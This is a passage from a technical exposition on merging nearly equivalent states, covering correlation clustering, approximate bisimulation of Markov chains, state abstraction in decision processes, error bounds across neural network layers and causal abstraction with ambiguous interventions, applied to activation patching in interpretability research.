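Counting mistakes also requires a finite sample, or something close to one. In an infinite set, two relations may each make infinitely many mistakes even though one is clearly better. De Clercq and Horsten extend the count to some infinite sets by comparing relations on larger and larger finite parts, but only when each item is related to finitely many others. That condition normally fails in a continuous activation space, where each activation is related to infinitely many others. Even when their extension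 applies, a closest relation may not exist, because for some relations every approximation can be improved.

### Zahn's problem and correlation clustering

In 1964, C. T. Zahn posed the problem of finding the equivalence relation with the fewest mistakes. Křivánek and Morávek (1986) proved in *NP-Hard Problems in Hierarchical-Tree Clustering* that deciding whether some equivalence relation makes at most a given number of mistakes is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size. If one exists, fast algorithms also exist for thousands of other hard problems.

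Křivánek and Morávek's proof starts from the exact cover problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a set and a list of triples of its members, whether some of the triples together contain every member exactly once. They turn each instance of the problem into a relation on a new set of objects in three steps.

1. They design the relation so that the objects divide into groups of three mutually related objects exactly when the answer to the exact cover question is yes.
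2. A group of three mutually related objects saves three mistakes compared with keeping them apart, or one per object. They prove that no other kind of class saves as much per object in this relation.
3. The total saving therefore equals the number of objects only if every class is such a group. An algorithm that found the fewest mistakes would thus answer the exact cover question.

The problem is much easier when the effect is a single number, such as a logit difference. Mannaa (2010), in *Cluster editing problem for points on the real line*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this case. As *Next Generation Cluster Editing* (2013) explains, it is enough to go through the points from left to right and decide after each one whether to end the class there. The best division of the first hundred points, for example, consists of a last class and the best division of the points before it, so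 the algorithm can reuse its earlier results. The problem is NP-hard when each effect is two numbers and the distance is Euclidean.

Computer scientists call this problem correlation clustering. In *Correlation clustering*, Bansal, Blum and Chawla label every pair of items as similar or different and look for the partition that agrees with as many labels as possible. Minimising the disagreements is the same as minimising De Clercq and Horsten's mistakes. In *Optimal Approximation for Constrained Correlation Clustering via Repulsion*, Cao and Xu (2026) note that the problem is also the same as cluster editing, which adds and deletes as few links as possible to turn a network into separate, fully linked groups.

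Since exact solutions are hard to find, researchers look for fast algorithms that guarantee a number of mistakes within some factor of the minimum. One simple method picks an item at random, puts it in a class with all the remaining items similar to it, and repeats. On average, it makes at most three times the minimum number of mistakes. This is the leader algorithm with the activations in random order, so the guarantee holds even though the partition depends heavily on the order. In the five-activation example, it makes three mistakes if it picks c first and two otherwise, for an average of 2.2.

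*Approximate Dual Separation for the Cluster LP* (García-Soriano and Schohn, 2026) gives the best guarantee so far. Its algorithm can get arbitrarily close to a factor of 1.3865, down from the previous 1.485. If the closest partition has 1,000 mistakes, the algorithm's partition has at most about 1,387. The guarantee also covers weights like those De Clercq and Horsten suggest, where the penalties for joining and separating a pair add up to 1. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 24/23, or about 1.043.

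These guarantees limit the number of mistakes but not the width of the classes. A researcher who wants every class to be at most ε wide can forbid the algorithm to join unrelated pairs. This is the approach from below, with mistakes counted. For problems with such prohibitions, Cao and Xu give an algorithm whose approximation factor can be made as close to 2 as one likes. They also show that no fast algorithm can do better if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture, a common assumption in proofs of this kind, is true. Requiring narrow classes therefore makes a good partition harder to find, and it also forces the algorithm to separate more related pairs.

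Cao and Xu point out that "true twins", which are related to each other and to exactly the same other items, stay together in every closest partition. These are the activations that the kernel groups together. No two of the activations a to e are true twins, which is consistent with no pair being together in all five closest partitions.

The closest partition also depends heavily on which activations are in the sample. Suppose a sample has 10 activations with effects near 0.00, 100 near 0.08 and 10 near 0.16, and the variation within each group is too small to change which pairs are related at ε = 0.10. Each group consists of true twins, so we only need to compare ways of combining whole groups. Putting everything in one class joins 10 × 10 = 100 unrelated pairs, while separating either outer group from the middle one breaks 10 × 100 = 1,000 related pairs. The closest partition therefore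 has one class with a diameter of about 0.16. If the outer groups have 100 activations each and the middle group has 10, one class joins 10,000 unrelated pairs, while separating one outer group breaks only 1,000 related pairs. The closest partition then has two classes, and the middle group can be placed with either outer group equally well.

The count also doesn't depend on the size of each mistake. Joining two activations whose effects differ by 0.11 adds as much to the count as joining two whose effects differ by 10, although treating the second pair as interchangeable would lead to far worse predictions.

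## How error grows when nearly equivalent states are merged

The number of pairs a partition misplaces doesn't tell us how wrong its predictions will be. Computer scientists have studied the size of this error most fully for Markov chains and decision processes, where merging nearly equivalent states is a common way to shrink a model that is too large to analyse. These systems run in steps, much as a neural network runs in layers, so an error in one step can carry over into the next.

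### Bisimulation and its approximate version

A labelled Markov chain has a finite set of states. Each state has a visible label and fixed probabilities of moving to each state at the next step. A bisimulation is an equivalence relation on the states in which equivalent states have the same label and the same probability of moving into each equivalence class. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. Replacing each class of bisimilar states with a single state gives a smaller chain, called the quotient. Programs that verify systems such as communication protocols often compute the quotient first, because this saves time and the quotient preserves most properties of interest.

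The definition is like that of the causal partition, except that the outcomes are classes of the partition being defined. Whether two states are equivalent therefore depends on which of their possible next states are equivalent.

Exact bisimilarity is as fragile as exact effect equivalence. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* that a tiny change to the transition probabilities can destroy bisimilarity, and in practice those probabilities are often estimated from data.

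The best-known approximate version is ε-bisimulation, a reflexive and symmetric relation that links only states with the same label. The next moves of any two related states can be paired so that, with probability at least 1 − ε, they end in states that are also related. If s is ε-bisimilar to t, and t to u, then s and u are 2ε-bisimilar but may not be ε-bisimilar, so ε-bisimilarity is another tolerance relation.

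*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives a chain of states that shows how far small differences can add up. With ε = 0.01, the chain has 101 states, and their probabilities of moving to a specially labelled state x rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each state is ε-bisimilar to the next, but the first never moves to x and the last always does. If we merge them all, the merged state needs a single probability of moving to x, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 for either the first state or the last.

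### The cost of merging two states

Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, measure the error from merging states by how much the original chain would have to change for the merge to be exact. A smaller chain is an ε-quotient of the original if it is the exact quotient of a chain made by changing each state's outgoing probabilities in the original by an L₁ distance of at most ε. The L₁ distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.

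Merging two ε-bisimilar states can introduce an error much larger than ε. Kiefer and Tang give an example in which ε is much smaller than 1/8 and one state, s₃, is ε-bisimilar to both s₁ and s₂. Merging s₃ with s₂ introduces an error of ε, but merging s₃ with s₁ introduces an error of at least 1/4 + ε. Merging all three introduces an error of only 2ε.

This can happen in a simple chain of the same kind. States A, B and C have the same label, while state x has a different label and transitions only to itself.

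| From | to A | to B | to C | to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

With ε = 0.01, B is ε-bisimilar to both A and C, but A and C are only 2ε-bisimilar. If we merge B and C, both move into the merged class about half the time. Their distributions over the classes are 0.02 apart, so replacing both with their midpoint changes each by 0.01.

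Suppose instead that we merge only A and B. A moves to C with probability 0.51 and never moves into the merged class, while B moves into the merged class with probability 0.50 and never moves to C. The distance is now 1.02, so the merge introduces an error of 0.51. A and B were ε-bisimilar only because a move to C counted as matching a move to B, and the new partition puts B and C in different classes. If we merge all three, the moves match again and the error is 0.02.

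When F is fixed in advance, as in a patching experiment that measures a logit difference, the effect distance between two activations doesn't depend on what else we merge. But if a researcher also merges activations at a later layer and defines effects by the resulting classes, the choice of what to merge at one layer can change how much error a merge at another layer introduces.

Merging whole components avoids the problem of separating B from C, but the error grows with the length of the chain. For every n, Kiefer and Tang construct a Markov chain in which n + 2 states form a sequence, each ε-bisimilar to the next, and show that merging them all introduces an error of at least (n + 1)ε. No fixed multiple of ε therefore bounds the error for every n. Their construction requires ε to shrink quickly as n grows. For n = 10, ε can be at most 1/384, so the bound 11ε is at most about 0.03. The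 example from Spork and colleagues, with probabilities from 0 to 1, shows that the total error can also be large in absolute terms.

### How the costs of successive merges add up

Kiefer and Tang's additivity lemma bounds the error from merging in several rounds. If a second chain is an ε₁-quotient of the first, and a third is an ε₂-quotient of the second, then the third is an (ε₁ + ε₂)-quotient of the first.

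1. Changing the first chain's outgoing probabilities by at most ε₁ per state makes the first merge exact.
2. The second merge requires changes of at most ε₂ to the probabilities of moving between classes. One can divide each of these changes among the members of a class without increasing the total.
3. By the triangle inequality, the two sets of changes together come to at most ε₁ + ε₂ per state.

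After i rounds of merging with tolerance ε, the total error is at most iε. If the probabilities were estimated from a sample with error up to ε₀, the result is an (ε₀ + iε)-quotient of the true chain.

The errors add rather than multiply because a step of a Markov chain cannot amplify a difference between two distributions over the current states. The step only moves probability between states, so if the distributions are an L₁ distance D apart before it, they are at most D apart after it.

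Small differences in each step can become large differences in long-run behaviour. If two states are ε-bisimilar, the probability of any property that depends only on the next k labels differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.63 after 100. Spork and colleagues credit the bound to Bian and Abate's *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* and give an example in which the difference equals it.

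The same reasoning applies to text that a language model generates one token at a time. Suppose patching in x or y gives next-token distributions whose total variation distance is at most 0.01, whatever text the model has produced so far. Then the probability that a 100-token continuation has a given property, such as mentioning Paris, can differ by up to 0.63 between the two patches.

With no limit on the number of steps, ε-bisimilarity alone gives no useful bound on how much two states' probabilities of reaching a goal can differ. For example, a state that moves to the goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays where it is is ε-bisimilar to a state that never moves, but their probabilities of eventually reaching the goal are 1 and 0. Spork and colleagues bound this difference for chains in which states that can't reach the goal have their own label. The difference is at most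 ε times the expected number of steps until the chain reaches either the goal or a state from which the goal is unreachable. With ε = 0.01 and an expected 20 steps, the probabilities differ by at most 0.20.

### Looking for a small quotient

Kiefer and Tang prove that deciding whether a chain has an ε-quotient with a given number of states is NP-complete, and that the problem is still NP-hard when that number is five. They use the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers p₁, …, pₙ add up to N. They set ε = 1/(2T), where T is the sum of all n numbers.

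1. A state s moves to state sᵢ with probability pᵢ/T. Another state, t, moves to t₁ with probability N/T and otherwise to t₂.
2. The states t₁ and t₂ behave slightly differently, and every sᵢ lies halfway between them. The tolerance allows merging each sᵢ with t₁ or with t₂, but does not allow merging t₁ with t₂.
3. To get down to five states, one has to choose a side for every sᵢ and also merge s with t. The numbers pᵢ on the side of t₁ must then add up to N, because the tolerance is too small to make up for a difference of even 1.

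This is hard because transitivity fails. Each sᵢ is close to both t₁ and t₂, which are too far apart to merge, so there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the middle states. *On the metric-based approximate minimization of Markov chains* proves that it is also NP-hard to find the chain with at most k states that is closest to the original by a standard measure of behavioural distance.

Kiefer and Tang therefore offer two fast algorithms that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest quotient. The first repeatedly merges the pair of states that requires the smallest change to merge, considering each pair alone, as long as that change is within the tolerance. The second, approximate partition refinement, starts with all the states in one class, splits them by label, and then keeps splitting any class whose members' distributions over the current classes differ by more than the tolerance. When no class needs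 splitting, it merges each class into a single state, averages the members' probabilities, and starts again on the smaller chain.

Starting from one class helps when two merges produce little error only if they happen together. In one of Kiefer and Tang's examples, s₁ often leads to s₂ and t₁ often leads to t₂, with nearly the same probabilities. Merging either s₁ with t₁ or s₂ with t₂ produces an error of 1/2 if the other pair is separate. The first algorithm examines one pair at a time, so it merges neither. The second starts with both pairs together and doesn't split them, because their transition probabilities nearly match when both pairs are merged.

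They tested the algorithms on models of randomised algorithms and communication protocols. They took chains whose exact quotient they knew, perturbed the probabilities, and checked whether the algorithms could recover the original classes. The table gives the number of states that approximate partition refinement found in two of these chains when the error in the probabilities was about 0.0001 per state.

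| | Herman's algorithm | Bounded retransmission protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 32 | 1,349 |
| Exact quotient of the original | 4 | 647 |
| Exact quotient after disturbance | 23 | 961 |
| Tolerance 0.00001 | 23 | 879 |
| Tolerance 0.0001 | 22 | 705 |
| Tolerance 0.001 | 4 | 647 |
| Tolerance 0.01 | 4 | 647 |
| Tolerance 0.1 | 4 | 196 |

The algorithm recovered the right number of states over a tenfold range of tolerances in one chain and a hundredfold range in the other. The method that merges one pair at a time never reduced Herman's algorithm below 22 states and did not finish within two hours on the large chains.

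These results are encouraging, but the original chains had exactly equivalent states, and the noise was small compared with the differences between classes. This is close to the case in which "nearly the same" is transitive. In the last row, the tolerance exceeds some of the real differences, and the retransmission protocol shrinks to 196 states instead of the correct 647. Nothing in the output shows that this answer is worse. In a chain whose probabilities vary continuously from state to state, there would be no original classes to recover.

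The order in which the algorithm processes states can also change the result. Kiefer and Tang describe a chain with three similar states and run approximate partition refinement with a tolerance of 0.1. If the algorithm reaches s₁ and s₂ before s₃, it groups the first two and splits off s₃. After that split, s₁ and s₂ look very different because they lead to different classes, so the algorithm separates them too and merges nothing. If it reaches s₁ and s₃ before s₂, it merges all three.

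### What is lost by requiring transitivity

Requiring an ε-bisimulation to be transitive makes it an equivalence relation, so the states in each class can be merged. Spork and colleagues study this restriction and find several drawbacks.

A chain may have no largest transitive ε-bisimulation. The union of any number of ordinary ε-bisimulations is also an ε-bisimulation, so every chain has a unique largest one. But the union of transitive ε-bisimulations may not be transitive. Suppose s and t are ε-bisimilar, as are t and u, but s and u are not. One transitive ε-bisimulation has the classes {s, t} and {u}, and another has {s} and {t, u}. Their union links s to t and t to u, so a transitive relation containing it would also have to link s to u, which are not ε-bisimilar.

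Requiring transitivity can also force us to separate states that behave identically. In an example from Spork and colleagues, the states s and t belong to two chains that also contain states u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄. States u₂ and u₃ are exactly bisimilar, while u₁ and u₄ are each ε-bisimilar to both of them but not to each other. A transitive ε-bisimulation can relate s to t only if it groups u₁ with either u₂ or u₃ and groups u₄ with the other, which separates u₂ from u₃.

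Suppose we first replace the chain containing s with its exact quotient, which merges u₂ and u₃ without losing information. The merged state can't be in the same class as both u₁ and u₄, so no transitive ε-bisimulation relates the simplified chain to the one containing t. Two chains can thus be exactly bisimilar while only one of them is approximately equivalent to a third. In correlation clustering, by contrast, true twins always stay together in a closest partition.

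The same example shows that additivity fails. The first chain is at distance 0 from its quotient and within ε of the third chain, but its quotient is not within ε + 0 of the third. This is consistent with Kiefer and Tang's lemma, which covers a single series of merges, each starting from the result of the last. Spork and colleagues compare chains with one another, and there a researcher can't add two small differences to bound the third. Four of the eight approximate relations in their survey are additive, and only the other four give classes suitable for merging.

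A small change won't always make two nearly equivalent chains exactly equivalent. Spork and colleagues prove that for any ε up to 1/4, however small, there are two ε-bisimilar chains that no change of 1/4 or less per state can make bisimilar. They also prove that deciding whether any transitive ε-bisimulation relates two given chains is NP-complete. Checking a proposed partition takes only polynomial time, so a researcher who has chosen classes in some other way can still test whether they qualify.

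### Lost reward in decision processes

A Markov decision process adds actions and rewards to a Markov chain. At each step an agent chooses an action, which determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The optimal value Q\*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

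Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, ask how much reward an agent loses if it treats similar states as the same. They describe a partition by a function φ that maps each state to its class. For a chosen quantity f, such as Q\*, an approximate state abstraction satisfies

if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then |f(s₁, a) − f(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

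If f is Q\* and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plans with the merged states and then acts in the original process loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value.

1. The value of an action in a merged state is off by at most ε because of the merge itself, plus γ times any error in the values of later states. If e is the largest total error, then e ≤ ε + γe, so e ≤ ε/(1 − γ).
2. The agent picks the action that looks best. Its value may be overestimated by e and that of the truly best action underestimated by e, so the choice can be worse by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
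3. The agent may lose this much at every step. Adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ again.

Discounting keeps the total finite even though the process never ends, but the bound quickly becomes useless as γ approaches 1. A policy's value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10. A tolerance of 0.01 already allows a loss of 2, and a tolerance of 0.05 allows a loss of 10, the full range.

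Another type of abstraction, closer to bisimulation, merges states if their rewards and their probabilities of moving to each class differ by at most η. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the bound for this type as

(2η + 2γ(m − 1)η)/(1 − γ)²,

where m is the number of classes. It corrects an earlier bound from Abel and colleagues, whose proof contained a mistake. The number of classes matters because the condition limits the difference for each destination class separately, and many small differences can add up. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, the bound is 1.82 for 10 classes and 18.02 for 100, more than the maximum possible value of 10.

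### Many partitions with the same guarantee

The definition of approximate state abstraction requires states in the same class to be within ε of each other, but it doesn't require states within ε of each other to share a class. This avoids the problem with transitivity because the definition doesn't treat "within ε" as an equivalence relation. It only limits how much states can differ within each class of a partition already chosen.

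As a result, many partitions meet the definition. If the only requirement is that no class be wider than 0.10, eight partitions of the five activations a to e qualify, including the one that merges nothing and the three maximal relations described earlier. All eight have the same worst-case guarantee, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer any of them as the macro-variable.

One way to choose among the qualifying partitions is to take the one with the fewest classes, but Abel (2020) notes in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that finding it is NP-hard in general. Abel instead divides the range of Q\* into buckets of width d and merges two states if, for every action, their values fall in the same bucket. This relation is transitive and easy to compute, and it satisfies the original definition with ε = d, so the bound on lost value still applies.

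The buckets can separate nearly identical states that fall on opposite sides of an edge, but Abel shows that this adds a limited number of classes. Within one class of the smallest abstraction, the values for each action span at most ε, so with d = ε at most one bucket edge falls between them. Each action can therefore split the class in two, and with k actions the bucket version has at most 2ᵏ times as many classes as the smallest abstraction. For 10 actions, that limit is a factor of 1,024.

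How much reward the agent loses depends on the task. Abel ran the Q\*-based abstraction on several standard problems while increasing ε. In Taxi, where the agent earns a reward only for completing a goal, the number of classes and the agent's performance were fairly stable up to ε = 0.02, and then both fell sharply. Abel attributes this to merging, which removed information the agent needed to reach the goal at all. In a randomly generated process, many policies were nearly optimal, so the agent could still do well without the information needed for the best one.

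The guarantees above also assume that the agent knows the original process. An agent that sees only classes has to learn how they behave, but a merged class has no single set of transition probabilities, because its average behaviour depends on how often the agent visits each member. Starre and colleagues show that successive observations may then be statistically dependent, which invalidates the usual proofs that learning succeeds. They repair the proof for the R-Max algorithm when the merged states have similar rewards and transitions. Abel proves that R-Max can make arbitrarily many mistakes when merging is based on Q\*, even though a good policy exists for the merged states.

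### Error through the layers of a network

If a researcher groups activations by their measured effects on the network's output, the diameter of a class already bounds the error, because F includes all the later layers. Error propagation becomes a separate problem when the researcher measures effects at an intermediate layer or merges activations at several layers at once.

The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the smallest number L for which two inputs a distance D apart always give outputs at most LD apart. Let eᵢ be the error after layer i, and let mᵢ be the new error from merging activations there. Then

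eᵢ ≤ Lᵢeᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ.

A step in a Markov chain multiplies a difference between states by at most 1, and a step in a decision process multiplies it by at most the discount factor γ. A network layer can multiply it by any factor. A single merge causes an output error of at most the original difference multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the later layers.

The bound on the total error depends far more on the factor by which each layer can multiply earlier error than on the error each merge adds. Suppose merging adds an error of 0.01 at each of 30 layers. The bound is 0.096 if every layer has a factor of 0.9, 0.30 if the factor is 1, 1.6 if it is 1.1, and more than 10 million if it is 2.

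*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) bounds the error of a method that merges similar neurons within each layer. An error of *ε* in one layer becomes at most *aε* + *b* in the next, where *b* comes from the new merges. The factor *a* is the product of the activation function's Lipschitz constant, the number of neurons in the previous layer, and a measure of the size of the weights. With a ReLU, 1,000 neurons and weights of at most 0.05, *a* would be 50.

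Bounds like these are usually far above the real error. A factor of 50 requires all 1,000 weights to have the largest possible size and all the errors to push the next neuron in the same direction. If the weights were all 0.05 in size but the errors had random signs, the errors would mostly cancel, and the typical factor would be about 0.05 × √1,000, or 1.6.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants also assumes that each layer stretches the error in the direction that the next one stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles u and halves v, and the next halves u and doubles v. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every activation unchanged and the true factor is 1. In Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, small changes in most directions barely affected the final layer, which suggests that this difference matters in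 practice.

Each transformer layer adds its result to the activation it receives. If the added part has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, the standard bound for the whole layer is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A bound of this form is never below 1, so it cannot be used to show that a layer shrinks an error, even if the added part cancels some of it.

Finally, a Lipschitz constant has to cover every possible activation, including the few where the network is most sensitive, so the bound can be far too loose elsewhere. The earlier example F(u, v) = 1/(1 + e^(−1000(u + v))) has a slope of 250 with respect to u + v at its steepest point. The large constant is justified there, since moving u + v from −0.002 to 0.002 changes the output by 0.76. But moving u + v from 1 to 2 changes the output by almost nothing, although the bound allows a change of 250.

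Limiting the inputs and following all the layers together gives a tighter bound. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) does this to compare a large network with a compressed version of it. The method joins the two into a single network that receives the same input, then uses the set of outputs this network can reach to bound the difference between them. For merged activations, a researcher can also patch in each member of a class and record the output. This measures the actual error for the members tested, but does not bound the error for an untested activation in the same class, which may lie on the other side of a sharp change in the output.

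## Intervening on a macro-variable whose members differ in effect

In the causal partition, setting the macro-variable to a value K has the same effect whichever activation in the class a researcher patches in. When the effects within a class only nearly match, the effect depends on which activation the researcher uses.

### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines discuss this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using total cholesterol as an example. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their simplified version, each is either low or high.

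| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium could leave the patient with a risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how it changes HDL and LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so the overall risk is about 0.48. The treatment could greatly lower or greatly raise that risk.

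They consider several ways to answer what medium cholesterol does to heart disease: report both probabilities, put a prior probability on each way of reaching medium, or answer "can't tell". Reporting only one of the two probabilities would be misleading, but a randomised trial of one drug would do just that. Its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite effect on heart disease.

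Averaging doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the average depends on the weights. If both ways of reaching medium are equally likely, the average risk is 0.45, slightly below the population's 0.48, so medium cholesterol looks mildly protective. But about 73% of the people in this population who already have medium cholesterol have the dangerous combination. Weighting by these shares gives an average risk of 0.61, which makes medium cholesterol look harmful.

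Spirtes and Scheines also change the example so that both ways of reaching medium give a heart disease risk of 0.3. This makes the effect on heart disease determinate, but the effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still ambiguous, with a probability of 0.2 or 0.9. Whether a class is safe to intervene on therefore depends on the chosen effect, just as effect equivalence does. The determinate case also requires two probabilities to be exactly equal. Faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal inference, rules out such coincidences, so Spirtes and Scheines have to modify it to allow for determinate effects.

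### A class of activations

The five activations a to e have effects 0.00, 0.08, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.33. Suppose a method sorts them into {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Setting the macro-variable to {c, d, e} can then give an effect of 0.15, 0.24 or 0.33, depending on which member is used. The difference between the largest and smallest of these effects, 0.18, is the diameter of the class.

Moving from {a, b} to {c, d, e} raises the output by 0.07 if we replace b with c, but by 0.33 if we replace a with e. Replacing c with e leaves the macro-variable unchanged but raises the output by 0.18. So a change within a class can affect the output more than a change from one class to another.

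The average effect of {c, d, e} is 0.24 if all three count equally. If 90% of the recorded activations are like c and 5% are like each of the others, the average is about 0.16. In a patching experiment, these weights come from the prompts the researcher used to collect activations. A different set of prompts can therefore change the measured effect of the macro-variable even though the network is the same.

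### When merging is safe

Xia and Bareinboim (2023), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, rule out this ambiguity with the abstract invariance condition. It requires that when two detailed states have the same high-level value, the variables they influence also end up with the same high-level values, whatever the unobserved background factors are. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model can reproduce all the relevant probabilities of a detailed model, including those for interventions and counterfactuals, exactly when the detailed model, or one with the same probabilities, meets this condition.

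They illustrate the condition with their own version of the cholesterol example, in which the risk of heart disease is 0.9 when LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 in the other three cases. The sum of LDL and HDL violates the condition because it merges a state with risk 0.9 (high LDL, low HDL) and a state with risk 0.1 (low LDL, high HDL). The difference, LDL minus HDL, satisfies the condition because it merges only "both low" and "both high", which both have risk 0.1.

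The condition compares outcomes separately for each setting of the background, which makes it stricter than a comparison of probabilities. Suppose the background is a fair coin, state x₁ produces the outcome 1 only on heads, and state x₂ produces it only on tails. Both states give the outcome a probability of 0.5, so they belong to the same class of the causal partition, but they disagree on every toss and violate the condition. In patching, the background is the rest of the prompt, so two activations would have to produce the same outcome in every prompt under study, not just on average.

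Outside neural networks, researchers rarely know the downstream functions well enough to check this. Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference* that without further knowledge, the only partition guaranteed to satisfy the condition puts every state in its own class. For example, putting a picture of an animal in the same class as a rotated copy is harmless if the outcome is the animal's species, but not if it is whether the animal is lying on its side.

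Their solution is to merge any two states connected by a series of transformations already known to leave the downstream effect unchanged. This is a transitive closure, but it is safe because every step preserves the effect exactly, so the whole chain does too. If each transformation could change the effect slightly, those changes could add up along a chain, and the merged states could differ substantially in effect.

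A researcher can test the condition directly in a neural network by patching in the members of a class. When the effect is a continuous quantity, the condition will almost always fail, for the same reasons that exact effect equivalence does.

### Choosing a member at random

One response is to accept that merging loses information and redefine an intervention on the macro-variable as a random choice among the members of the class, as Xia and Bareinboim (2025) do in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. In their example, two insurance companies each sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under cheap plan 1 and 0.1 under cheap plan 2. Company A sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and company B does the reverse.

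"Give the customer a cheap plan" now means choosing plan 1 or plan 2 with the probabilities the customer's company would have used. For company A, the probability of a successful claim is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For company B, it is 0.26.

To build the high-level model, Xia and Bareinboim split the plan into a visible part, its price category, and a hidden part, which identifies the specific plan within that category. The model keeps the visible part as a variable and treats the hidden part as random background. They prove that this model agrees with the detailed one on every high-level question, provided that an intervention sets the price category and leaves the hidden part random.

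The high-level model needs a causal link from the company to the claim's success, which the detailed model lacks. The company doesn't influence whether a claim succeeds once the plan is fixed, but it does when only the price category is fixed, because it affects which cheap plan the customer is likely to get.

The same thing could happen with activations. Suppose the output depends only on the activation at one layer, and consider the prompts that lead to the class {c, d, e}. 80% of the English prompts produce c and 20% produce e, while for French prompts the shares are reversed. Setting the macro-variable to {c, d, e} then gives an average effect of about 0.19 for English prompts and 0.29 for French ones. A researcher who recorded only the classes might wrongly conclude that some information about the language bypasses this layer and reaches the output.

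Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that there are many ways to choose a member at random. They choose members according to their natural frequencies, given the variables that influence them. Kroeger and colleagues object that this approach needs extra assumptions about the form of the random choice and lets researchers work out fewer causal effects from the available data.

### Worst-case and average error

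We can also give each class a single predicted effect and measure how wrong that prediction can be. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines this error for any detailed causal model and high-level causal model, given a function that translates detailed states into high-level ones.

1. Carry out an intervention in the detailed model, let the model run, and translate the result into high-level terms.
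2. Translate the intervention itself into high-level terms, and let the high-level model run.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, and take the largest distance over all allowed interventions and background conditions.

If this largest distance is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction of the detailed one. Beckers and colleagues match the background conditions of the two models to minimize the error. With α = 0, the definition reduces to exact abstraction.

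When each activation's effect is a single number, the best prediction for a class is the midpoint between its smallest and largest effects, and the worst error is half the class's diameter. With the classes {a, b} and {c, d, e}, the best predictions are 0.04 and 0.24, and α = 0.09. Limiting α therefore limits the diameter of the classes, and many partitions can satisfy such a limit.

Translating a detailed model into a high-level one can also magnify its errors. Beckers and colleagues show that if the detailed model is wrong by up to α, the high-level model can be wrong by up to kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation stretches the distance between a true result and an approximate one. A sharp boundary between classes makes k large. For example, if outputs below 1 get the label 0 and all others get the label 1, the outputs 0.999 and 1.001 differ by 0.002 but their labels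 differ by 1, so k is at least 500.

The worst case may be one that nobody would bring about. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't normally superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if that would give the right average temperature. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a version that weights each way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability. It averages the error over these ways and over the background conditions, and takes the maximum only over the high-level interventions. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) relaxes the worst-case requirement to one that holds on average over all pairs of a cause and an outcome, according to *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*.

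A class with a low average error can still contain activations with large errors. Suppose a class contains 1,000 activations and its predicted effect is 0. If 990 of them have an effect of 0 and the other ten have an effect of 1, the average error is 0.01 but the worst error is 1. If every activation in a second class has an effect of 0.01, and the predicted effect is again 0, the average error is the same but the worst error is only 0.01. The difference matters when the prompts change. If a new set of prompts made the ten exceptional activations come up half the time, the average error of the first class would rise to 0.50, while the average error of the second would stay at 0.01 however often each of its activations came up.

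Worst-case error has the opposite weakness, because a single unusual activation can make a useful abstraction look worthless. In a continuous space, the maximum may come from an activation that no prompt produces. Beckers and colleagues also consider the probability that the error is at least some size β. If the members are equally likely and β = 0.5, this probability is 1% for the class with ten exceptions and zero for the other, so it distinguishes two classes that the average does not.

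### A theorem about approximate partitions

Huang, Lu and Tolbert propose a different relaxation in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* and state a theorem that partitions satisfying it always exist. They divide both the causes and the outcomes into classes. The partitions are ε-regular if, for every class of causes and every class of outcomes, the average probability of the outcomes given the causes stays within ε of its original value when each class is narrowed to any subset containing more than a fraction ε of its members.

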